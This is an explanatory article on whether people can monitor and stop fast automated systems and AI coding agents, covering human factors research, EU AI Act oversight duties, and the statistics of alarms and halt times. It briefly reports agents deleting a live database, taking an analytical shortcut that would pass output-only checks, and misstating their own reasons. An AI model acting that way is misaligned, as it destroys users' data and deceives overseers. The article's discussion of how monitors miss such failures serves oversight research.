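# Human ability to monitor and correct fast automated systems

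## What people do when they supervise an automated system

A person who supervises an automated system watches a machine do the work, ready to correct or stop it. Pilots supervise autopilots this way, and control-room operators supervise power stations and chemical plants. Many software developers now supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Plans for safe AI often rely on such a supervisor, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The question of whether people can do this job is much older, and belongs to human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together.

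An ordinary software job shows what the supervisor has to do. One of the 19 developers whom Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched at work was using Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to move a blog's backend to PostgreSQL, a database system. Suppose that in a job like this the agent prepares a command to delete some old tables, and that the command points at the live database when it should point at a test copy. To save the data, the developer has to get through five steps:

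1. Notice. The command is one line in a log that may run to hundreds.
2. Understand. The developer has to work out which database the command will touch, and the agent's own commentary may mislead. One of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed reckoned that the agent was wrong about its own reasons a tenth of the time, and sounded very confident anyway.
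3. Decide whether to let the agent go on, correct it or stop it.
4. Act, by pressing a key, refusing permission or cutting off access.
5. Wait for the system to stop. A deletion that has already reached the database may finish after the keypress.

All five have to fit inside the intervention window, the time between the first sign of a problem and the moment its harm can no longer be prevented. A developer who does the first four well can still lose the tables if the fifth comes too late. Correcting an agent in mid-task is also difficult. Another of the developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that giving the right context to an agent that had gone off course did not correct it, and that the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

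### Supervisory control

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop of nine experts, gives a strict and a loose definition. In the strict sense, a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer closes the control loop: it acts, senses the result and acts again. The loose sense also covers a computer that turns a person's commands into detailed actions without immediate feedback. A coding agent that runs tests, reads the errors and tries again fits the strict definition. A lift whose operator presses "door open" for a late passenger is a simpler example of the same kind.

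The term "supervisory control" comes from a comparison with managing staff, who turn general directions into detailed work and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that a supervisor who sees only summaries cannot be aware of everything that happens in the system, and may not be able to absorb it all even with full access.

They describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. The five steps of the database example all fall within monitoring and intervening. Park and colleagues reworked the cycle for coding agents because the older machines mostly carried out what people had specified, whereas an agent works out how to reach the goal. Their version has seven stages (Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets). It resembles the original cycle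 partly because the researchers showed participants the original before asking them to draw their own.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

A supervisor who approves each action sees an approval prompt, a request by the agent for permission, before anything happens. This removes the first and last of the five steps, because the prompt alerts the supervisor and nothing is running yet that would need to be stopped. However, it also produces a great many prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code by default asked before running commands or modifying files, which led to "approval fatigue", in which people stopped paying close attention to what they approved.

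That default has changed. Since August 14, new sessions on most individual and team plans have sent each action through an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The prompts return only if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

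Watching with the power to interrupt is a different job, because the person must do all five steps while the machine keeps running. It is unclear how many developers do this. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a usage study by Anthropic in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps than newcomers but interrupted more often. But the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and some relied on rough cues, such as a task running abnormally long.

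The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a person can interrupt an agent after a well-timed glance, without watching steadily. The interviews also date from July and August 2025, and twelve of the 17 developers worked at one large technology company. The developers tended to split work into small pieces that an agent finished quickly, so people who leave an agent running for an hour may behave differently.

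Those developers discussed reviewing afterwards more than any other form of oversight. It removes the time pressure, but it comes too late for irreversible harm, and some harm leaves no trace where the reviewer looks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that code review checks the code, where a command the agent ran or a password it read may never show up. Reviewers also miss errors that are visible in principle. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 of 21 experienced users of coding agents named subtle bugs that pass review among their leading concerns. Such a bug is a silent defect, an error that sets off no alarm and passes the checks provided.

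People review an automated system's work more carefully when the stakes are higher. In a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, one developer read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while another was content to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. However closely they review, developers can leave themselves less to catch later by forbidding certain actions or agreeing on a plan with the agent beforehand.

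### Four terms for the supervisor's state of mind

Situation awareness means knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what it will do next. *Situational Awareness*, a topic page from the engineers' association IEEE, follows the engineer Mica Endsley in calling these three levels perception, comprehension and projection. A developer reaches all three by seeing the agent open a connection, recognising that it is to the live database and expecting a deletion next.

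The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty of stepping in well after a machine has been doing the work. For example, when the agent halts with an error after forty minutes, the developer is fully alert but cannot tell which tables have already moved. Endsley studied this problem by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field. After the program failed, low situation awareness went together with slower decisions. The most likely cause was that people had shifted from actively working on the task to passively taking in information.

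Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. A developer who stops opening the test results after one good week is complacent if the agent still breaks something in one job out of ten. Someone who rarely checks a system that almost never fails is not necessarily complacent, because they may be using their time sensibly.

Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a developer pays attention to an agent's report that a backup is complete, but approves the deletion without opening the backup.

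Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews the experiments on both and proposes a single model to explain them. It finds that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Complacency therefore depends at least partly on workload, and telling people to be more careful may not prevent it.

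The out-of-the-loop problem may have more than one source. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had twelve volunteers supervise a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes, with gaps of 8 to 92 seconds between the events they had to judge. People responded more slowly after long gaps. Their eye movements after a long gap also differed from those late in the session, when the researchers expected a vigilance decrement (a fall in detection of rare events as time spent watching increases). The sample was too small and the task too artificial to settle much about pilots, but the result gives some reason to think that people who have drifted away from a task need different help from people who are tired of watching.

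### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why supervision is hard. A designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable tries to remove them from the system by automating whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate, above all watching for trouble and taking over when it comes. But the automation has removed the practice and involvement that those tasks need.

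Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting it. Bainbridge argues that after a long spell of only watching, the experienced operator may have become a beginner again. Operators usually take over because something has already gone wrong, and the work then demands more skill than average.

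Taking over also requires two kinds of knowledge. The first is how the plant behaves, which people learn by running it and seeing what their actions do. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She reports a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The second is knowledge of the plant's present state. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act at once doesn't have that time and must decide with minimal information.

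Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, but someone still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

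The most far-reaching point in Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Designers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so even an alert person cannot check in real time that each decision is correct. The monitor can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was too weak to make the decisions, it is a poor standard for accepting them.

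The paper is a five-page argument with examples mostly from process plants and cockpits, and some of the evidence it cites is mixed. In one pair of results, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. She thinks people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. She recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, regular practice for slower failures, and a reliable automatic response for failures that unfold within seconds. If engineers cannot supply that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argues that they should not build the plant.

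*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later paper on Bainbridge's theme, argues that training, procedures and automation all tend to treat human variability as a fault to remove, though few of them would work if people did not adapt. Bainbridge had similarly observed that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions do not cover a situation.

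Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that extended use of AI wears down the capacities that oversight requires. They add that the person overseeing an agent is usually also its user and wants the job finished, a complication that plant operators do not face in the same form. Their position paper draws on other people's evidence, but examples of lost involvement are easy to find. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about wanting to make a very small change, something like a font size, and spending quite a bit of time just understanding the code because the agent had written it.

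The analogy holds better for some agents than for others. An agent that works on a separate copy of the code can stop at any moment with almost nothing lost, so its supervisor can work without time pressure, which is when Bainbridge thought people do well. An agent with access to a live database is more like an aircraft in flight. In both cases, supervisors may lose their skills over time.

### Where critical thinking comes in

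One proposed answer to these problems is that supervisors should think critically, but people use that term for almost any kind of mental effort. *Critical Thinking* (Facione, 1990) reports a definition from a Delphi study, in which experts answer successive rounds of questions and revise their views after reading one another's anonymous arguments. The 46 participants, about half of them philosophers, defined critical thinking as "purposeful, self-regulatory judgment which results in interpretation, analysis, evaluation, and inference", together with an explanation of the basis for that judgment. They named six core skills, which are those four, explanation, and self-regulation, meaning the examination and correction of one's own reasoning.

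The experts agreed almost unanimously on analysis, evaluation and inference, and a little less on the rest. About two thirds thought the term also covers attitudes such as inquisitiveness. They were describing an ideal for college teaching rather than for supervising automated systems. For supervision, it is enough to define critical thinking as deliberate evaluation of claims, evidence and alternatives before accepting a conclusion or acting on it.

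On that definition, critical thinking differs from three other things the developer in the database example needs: attention to spot the command in the log, a quick reaction to hit the stop key in time, and knowledge of databases to recognise that the command deletes tables. The developer thinks critically when asking what shows that this is the test copy and whether some other explanation fits. Facione's panel similarly held that not every useful mental process is critical thinking, and that using it well in a particular setting often requires knowledge of the subject. Whether the skill carries over from one setting to another is a separate question.

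Critical thinking helps mainly with the second and third steps, understanding and deciding. It can help indirectly with the first if supervisors examine their own habits and realise that they have stopped checking. It does not make the machine stop sooner, and because it is deliberate, it uses up part of the intervention window.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers in this field have had trouble choosing a method from early on. Sheridan and Hennessy compare three methods. Observing real systems captures the work as it is, but researchers cannot arrange for a failure to happen. They can in a simulator, but the equipment and training are expensive. Small laboratory tasks give the tightest control but may leave out whatever matters most in the real job. Workshop members also considered experienced participants essential, which matters when interpreting studies that used novices.

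Research on AI agents also draws on other sources. Interviews and surveys record what developers believe they do. Usage records count approvals and interruptions but do not show whether anyone read the text on the screen. Incident reports can trace a failure minute by minute, but they cover cases where something went wrong, so they cannot by themselves show how often supervisors succeed. Trials of training or of a redesigned task come closest to showing what would help, provided they test people on failures they did not practice in training.

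## What laws, developers and researchers ask of human overseers

EU lawmakers described the job of human overseers in Article 14 of the AI Act, and in autumn 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI published rules for how their models should treat the people in charge of them. Researchers disagree about whether people can do what these texts require.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems. These include, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that moves a blog's database would normally fall outside the article. Suppose instead that a company uses an agent to rank job applicants and email the rejections, and that a recruiter oversees it. Under the official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the recruiter must be able to do six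 things:

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do. The recruiter needs to know, for instance, if the agent reads scanned CVs badly.
2. Monitor it and detect anomalies, such as a sudden run of rejections from one university.
3. Remain aware of automation bias. After two hundred sensible rankings, the recruiter has to remember that the next one could be wrong.
4. Interpret the output correctly. A low score could mean a weak candidate or a CV with a missing page.
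5. Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output.
6. Intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. If the agent is halfway through a batch of emails, the recruiter has to know which ones have gone out.

These duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, which must design and supply it so that overseers can do all this. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A provider could therefore meet its duty by supplying a system that a well-prepared recruiter could oversee, even if the recruiter assigned to it cannot.

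The requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias is weaker than it sounds, because a person can be aware of a bias and still act on it. A warning on the screen also doesn't reduce the workload of a recruiter with 400 applications to review. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes an uneven division of responsibility for reducing this bias between providers and deployers. The division matters because the provider designs the warning, while the deployer decides how many applications the recruiter handles in a day.

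Article 14 sets no time limit for noticing a problem or stopping the system, although whether an intervention works often depends on how long it takes. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face from camera footage, it requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

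None of these requirements applies yet. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring. The rules for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The amendment delayed the hiring rules by 16 months from their original date of August 2026, but it did not change the list of things an overseer must be able to do.

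The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the amendment. These standards would turn the Act's general requirements into specifications engineers can build to. Organisations also previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, but the amendment only requires them to take measures to support its development.

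### What Microsoft and OpenAI ask for

Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to keep humans in "meaningful control" and to guide model development from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

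In October, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) highlights a new principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Models should also be truthful about what they know, what they do and where they are uncertain.

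The revised Model Spec may change little in practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one, both philosophically and practically. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

Both companies have mainly written rules for the model, so readers have to infer what they expect of people. Someone must direct the model, see what it is doing, correct it and stop it. A model that followed these rules would be easier to stop, because the recruiter's stop button would work and the agent would not try to get around it. But the recruiter would still have to notice that something was wrong. An honest agent can help by reporting its doubts, though it cannot report a mistake it hasn't detected.

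### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) start from the claim that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk. They argue that an effective overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. In their view, someone who has the power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for what happens. They also require fitting intentions because a person can be fully responsible for an outcome and not care about it.

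Suppose the recruiter has a stop button but cannot follow the agent's log, and the agent has begun rejecting everyone with a gap in their employment history.

The recruiter can use the button to prevent the next rejection, but not to recall emails already sent. The button is less useful if a manager demands a written explanation every time somebody presses it.

The recruiter fails the knowledge requirement. The log may record every score, but if the recruiter cannot connect the scores to the employment gaps, they will see no reason to press the button. They could still press it occasionally, but they would interrupt good runs as readily as bad ones.

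Self-control is roughly the ability to follow through on a decision. A recruiter who plans to open every tenth application but has stopped by four in the afternoon lacks it at that moment. An unreadable log probably makes self-control harder, because it is hard to keep checking when the checks never reveal anything.

The recruiter's intentions depend mostly on the employer. A recruiter who is paid a bonus for filling posts quickly may want the agent to keep running.

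The button therefore meets part of one condition. Article 14 covers more. Its list deals with power and knowledge in some detail, but it addresses self-control only through awareness of automation bias and leaves out intentions. "Enough" power and "suitable" knowledge are hard to measure, so the four conditions are more useful for finding out what an overseer lacks than for certifying that an overseer is good enough.

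### Green's objection and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume, without examining the assumption, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that the evidence suggests they cannot. He concludes that policies relying on ineffective oversight legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms, because they create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm.

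If he is right, requiring human oversight can be worse than not requiring it, because an agency may buy a poor system it would otherwise have turned down, on the grounds that an employee will check the results.

Some evidence supports part of Green's argument. Johann Laux, who leads a research project on the law of human oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, noted on an institute podcast that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. This does not show that agencies buy worse systems as a result, which is the step on which that argument most depends.

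This accountability worry is known as the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Laux's example is the safety driver in Uber's fatal self-driving crash in Arizona in 2018, who was streaming a television show at the time. He does not excuse the driver, but he asks why anyone designed such a boring job.

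Green wants to shift the burden of proof to agencies without removing people from decisions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce empirical evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the agency's case.

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Laux agrees that overseers are often unreliable because they lack competence or have bad incentives. But democracies have long dealt with unreliable officials by building distrust into their institutions, for example by making officials give reasons and having several people decide together. The same methods could work for overseers. A second recruiter might recheck a random sample of rejections, and both recruiters would have to explain any disagreement.

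Laux also wants organisations to test their overseers. He said on the podcast that a company can hand someone two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, then tick the box for "instructed". To find out whether the instructions worked, it would have to test what the person does with them. Laux concedes that such testing is slow and expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses the same problem for Article 14.

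Green and Laux largely agree, then, on the need for evidence. They differ more over how much to hope for from a well-supported overseer, and Laux's own examples are mixed on that point. In one, an AI developer supplies a fairness rule requiring each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system proposes inviting four men and three women. The women's rate of 30% is only 75% of the men's 40%, so the proposal breaks the rule. But the overseer and the overseer's boss may both feel that the proposal is fair enough, and clearer screens and better training would not settle whether it is.

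Speed is a harder problem. Laux thinks agents now work so fast that nobody can meaningfully oversee them while they run without relying on other AI tools, which he compares to a hall of mirrors. Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture was more hopeful on the same podcast. He described an insurer that uses independent AI systems to check its claims-handling agents so that staff can focus on the highest risks. Accenture advises that insurer and Shah gave no error rates, so his example shows that such an arrangement exists but gives little evidence of how well it works. The staff also have to judge whether to believe the checking system.

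### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a biology laboratory

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh study people who check agents' work for a living. They describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on ordinary research tasks. Passi also co-wrote the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues and the position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the three works are not independent.

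Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the agent, can see what it is doing and have control over it. In the systems they observed, builders concentrated on ways to intervene, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. They distinguish three oversight practices by whether the person acts before, during or after the agent's run.

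Auditing means reconstructing afterwards what an agent did. In one task, an agent had to work out whether fruit flies moved differently when a small light was on. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent would have passed if judged on its output alone. The team found the fault only by going through the procedure, and recognised it because they knew how the laboratory does such analyses.

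This kind of auditing takes time. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, in which the agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, which takes roughly half an hour to read.

Real-time monitoring means watching for problems while the agent works. As a shortcut, the laboratory's lead researcher suggested checking a plot of a walking fly's left and right leg tips. The legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Passi and Singh conclude that builders should show people a few informative signs like this one instead of a scrolling log.

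The plot does not reveal every error, however. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between these programming languages can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look right. The team also ran its agents without watching them continuously and examined the results afterwards, so the example shows what a good warning sign looks like, but not whether someone would spot it in time to stop a running agent.

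A person steers an agent before the run by setting limits, granting permissions and explaining the task. This removes the time pressure but requires foresight. The team argued over how much of the method to put in the instructions. The agent had to guess when they included too little, but the scientists worried that including too much would "smuggle a solution" into the test and teach them nothing about the agent. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions. Contrary to the lead researcher's expectation, detailed instructions made it produce more text, which made it cost more to run.

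These scientists were in a better position than most overseers because they knew the subject, were looking for mistakes, and on many tasks already knew roughly what the answer should be. The recruiter has none of those advantages. Passi and Singh suggest that builders let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. The recruiter, for example, might click on a rejection and find the employment gap. Passi and Singh also suggest that employers decide in advance who may halt an agent and give that person the time and training to do it, but they did not test either proposal.

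## How much time and attention an intervention needs

A supervisor can prevent harm only if five times add up to less than the intervention window:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time for the machine to stop < intervention window

The total time a developer takes for the five steps in the database example has to fit within the window on the day something goes wrong, so it isn't enough for the average to fit. If the total varies evenly around an average equal to the window, the developer will be too late about half the time.

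The condition covers only one person dealing with one real problem, but supervisors also have to tell real problems from harmless events, and many look after several agents at once. Signal detection theory, from psychology, addresses false alarms, and a formula from robotics addresses the number of agents.

### Reaction time

To measure simple reaction time, psychologists ask someone to press a key as soon as a light comes on. A healthy young adult takes about a fifth of a second. Choice reactions, in which each of several signals has its own key, take longer. Hick's law describes how much longer:

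reaction time = a + b × log₂(n)

Here n is the number of equally likely alternatives, a is the time that doesn't depend on n, and b is the extra time for each doubling of n. Both constants vary with the person and the task. With plausible values of 0.2 seconds for a and 0.15 seconds for b, a person would take 0.35 seconds to choose between two keys, 0.5 seconds with four keys and 0.65 seconds with eight.

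Hick's law does not hold for every kind of response. *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection* (Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues, 2005) notes that the time people take to start an eye movement does not depend on how many responses are possible. A developer may therefore look quickly at the right part of a crowded screen and still be slow to choose a response. A later version of the law covers signals that are not equally likely, but it predicts the average reaction time, which depends mostly on common events. It therefore gives little guidance on how fast someone reacts to a rare failure.

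All these figures are lower bounds. People in reaction-time experiments know every signal that can appear, have learned the right response to each and are waiting for the next one, but the developer has to work out what the command does. Reading alone takes seven or eight seconds for a 30-word command and comment, at the roughly 240 words a minute that Passi and Singh used in their estimate for an agent's log. Even drivers in simulators, whose task is far more familiar, typically need several seconds to take back control.

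### A deletion that takes nine seconds

In one incident, a coding agent deleted a database in nine seconds. Suppose the first sign appears when the deletion starts, and the developer can still save the data at any point before it ends. If the developer takes one second to notice the command, seven to understand it, and half a second each to decide and to press a key, the response takes all nine seconds and leaves no time for the machine to stop.

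OpenAI's central system for stopping its internal AI jobs can take up to 35 seconds after the order. If a developer took nine seconds to react and then used a halt that slow, the response could take 44 seconds. To stop the nine-second deletion before it finished, the developer would then need to see the first sign 35 seconds before it began. This combination is hypothetical, since the deletion and the halt time come from different systems. Most of the delay would come from the halt, so even a developer who reacted instantly could be 26 seconds too late.

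### Telling a problem from a normal event

Noticing also depends on how clearly a bad action differs from a good one. Signal detection theory treats this as a decision about uncertain evidence. Bad actions produce more evidence of being bad, on average, than good actions do, but the ranges for the two overlap because some harmless commands look alarming and some harmful ones look routine. The supervisor, or an automatic monitor, raises an alarm whenever the evidence passes a cutoff.

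An alarm is a hit if the action is bad and a false alarm if it is harmless. Silence is a miss if the action is bad and a correct rejection if it is harmless. The hit rate is the share of bad actions that set off an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that do.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average evidence from bad actions and the average from harmless ones:

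d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. For a monitor with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.05) is −1.64. Their difference, d′, is about 2.9. A monitor that guessed at random would have equal hit and false-alarm rates, and so a d′ of zero.

The criterion is the position of the cutoff. A common measure of it is minus half the sum of the same two z values, which gives 0.18 here. A positive value means the monitor leans towards staying silent, in this case slightly.

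The hit rate alone can mislead, since a supervisor who objects to everything catches every bad action. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) explains that when hits fall, false alarms rise if sensitivity has dropped, but fall if the person has become more reluctant to report anything. A clearer display may improve sensitivity, while a change in what the employer rewards may affect how willing the person is to report. If false alarms were already rare, they cannot fall much further, so the two explanations become hard to tell apart.

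The formula also assumes that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley point out in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that guesses break this assumption. Someone who guesses because their mind has wandered is not weighing evidence. Two observed rates are too few to separate the effects of poor sensitivity, a strict criterion, lapses of attention and guessing.

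### Why most alarms about rare failures are false

A monitor that catches 90% of bad actions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones can still produce mostly false alarms if bad actions are rare. Suppose it checks 100,000 actions by an agent, and one in 1,000 is bad. It catches 90 of the 100 bad actions and wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The developer receives 5,085 alarms, of which 90, or about 1.8%, are real.

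A stricter criterion prevents many of the false alarms but makes the monitor miss more of the bad actions. In the table, d′ stays at 2.9 and only the criterion changes.

| False alarm rate | Hit rate | False alarms | Bad actions missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 4,995 | 10 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 73% | 999 | 27 | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 100 | 57 | 30% |

To keep a 90% hit rate and have half its alarms be real, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09% and a d′ of about 4.4. Overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing a cutoff, because a developer who approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the monitor in the top row.

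*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* argues that because car collisions are so rare, even a sensitive warning system gives mostly false warnings.

People stop responding to such alarms partly because of their experience with them. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, argue that operators can get a sense of what share of alarms are real, but not of the underlying hit and false alarm rates. A developer who checks 50 of the alarms in the example has about a 40% chance of finding no problems.

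Ignoring alarms can also be a sensible way to save time. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, checking all 5,085 takes about 170 hours, or nearly two hours for each bad action found. That much time is worth spending to find an action that would wipe a live database, but not one that would misname a variable.

In experiments, people respond less as the share of real alarms falls. Manzey and colleagues report that participants in a study by Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were real, but clearly more slowly at 25%. In another experiment that Manzey and colleagues review, most people roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real. This is a poor strategy, because someone who responds to a random quarter of the alarms will miss most of the real ones.

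Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants. When half or fewer of the alarms were real and participants had no way to check them, most ignored a significant number. When they could check an alarm against other data, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort, though this result changed when they had more other tasks to do. The developer with a readable log is therefore better off than someone who has only a red light. But the lowest share of real alarms in these experiments was 10%, more than five times the share in the example.

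*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even a low false alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers when most of a coding agent's actions are harmless, and recommends sending them only selected cases. It cites an experiment in which sending only selected cases improved detection by about 15% at a false alarm rate of 1%. The experiment used staged covert misbehaviour, and the paper has no measurements of reviewers' time or of the defects they missed.

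Checking only selected actions could greatly increase the share of alarms that are real. Suppose only 2,000 of the 100,000 actions can change the live database, and all 100 bad actions are among them. If the monitor checks only those 2,000, it produces 90 real alarms and 95 false ones, so nearly half are real. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because harmless changes to a live database look more like harmful ones than ordinary file edits do.

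### How many agents one person can supervise

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define fan-out as the limit on how many robots one person can run. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to put it right.

Suppose a developer can leave each coding agent alone for ten minutes, and each check takes two. After checking one agent, the developer has ten minutes before it needs attention again, which is enough to check five others. The formula counts those five and adds the original:

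fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6

A developer who supervises six agents, and must spend two minutes checking each one every twelve minutes, is busy all the time. If one check takes three minutes, every later check is late. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Four agents would keep the developer busy 67% of the time and five would raise that to 83%, so by that threshold the developer should supervise at most four.

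The formula treats all agents as alike. For a mixed team, *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) checks whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with the others. If one coding agent can be left for only four minutes, the developer can check just two others in the meantime, so the team shrinks to three. A developer who visited that agent twice in every round could manage five in total, again with no time to spare.

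Neglect time is hard to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), first tried leaving simulated robots alone and timing how long they made progress. This consistently overestimated how long people would leave the robots alone, because users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or did not trust it to handle small problems. Olsen and Wood then switched to measuring the time from one command until the user gave the next or the robot stopped making progress.

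*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long the person supervising it thinks it can. For example, if coding agents can safely work alone for ten minutes, a developer who returns to each one after four minutes can supervise only three. A developer who waits twenty minutes can take on more agents, but leaves each of them in trouble for ten minutes. In the paper's experiment, the two most common models of fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage, both gave estimates that were too high.

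Coding agents make these estimates even harder. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes their abilities as "jagged", meaning strong in some areas and weak in others. An agent that is safe alone for ten minutes on one task may therefore go wrong within one minute on the next. An agent may also seem to be making progress when it isn't. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot rapidly approaching its target but about to enter a dead end.

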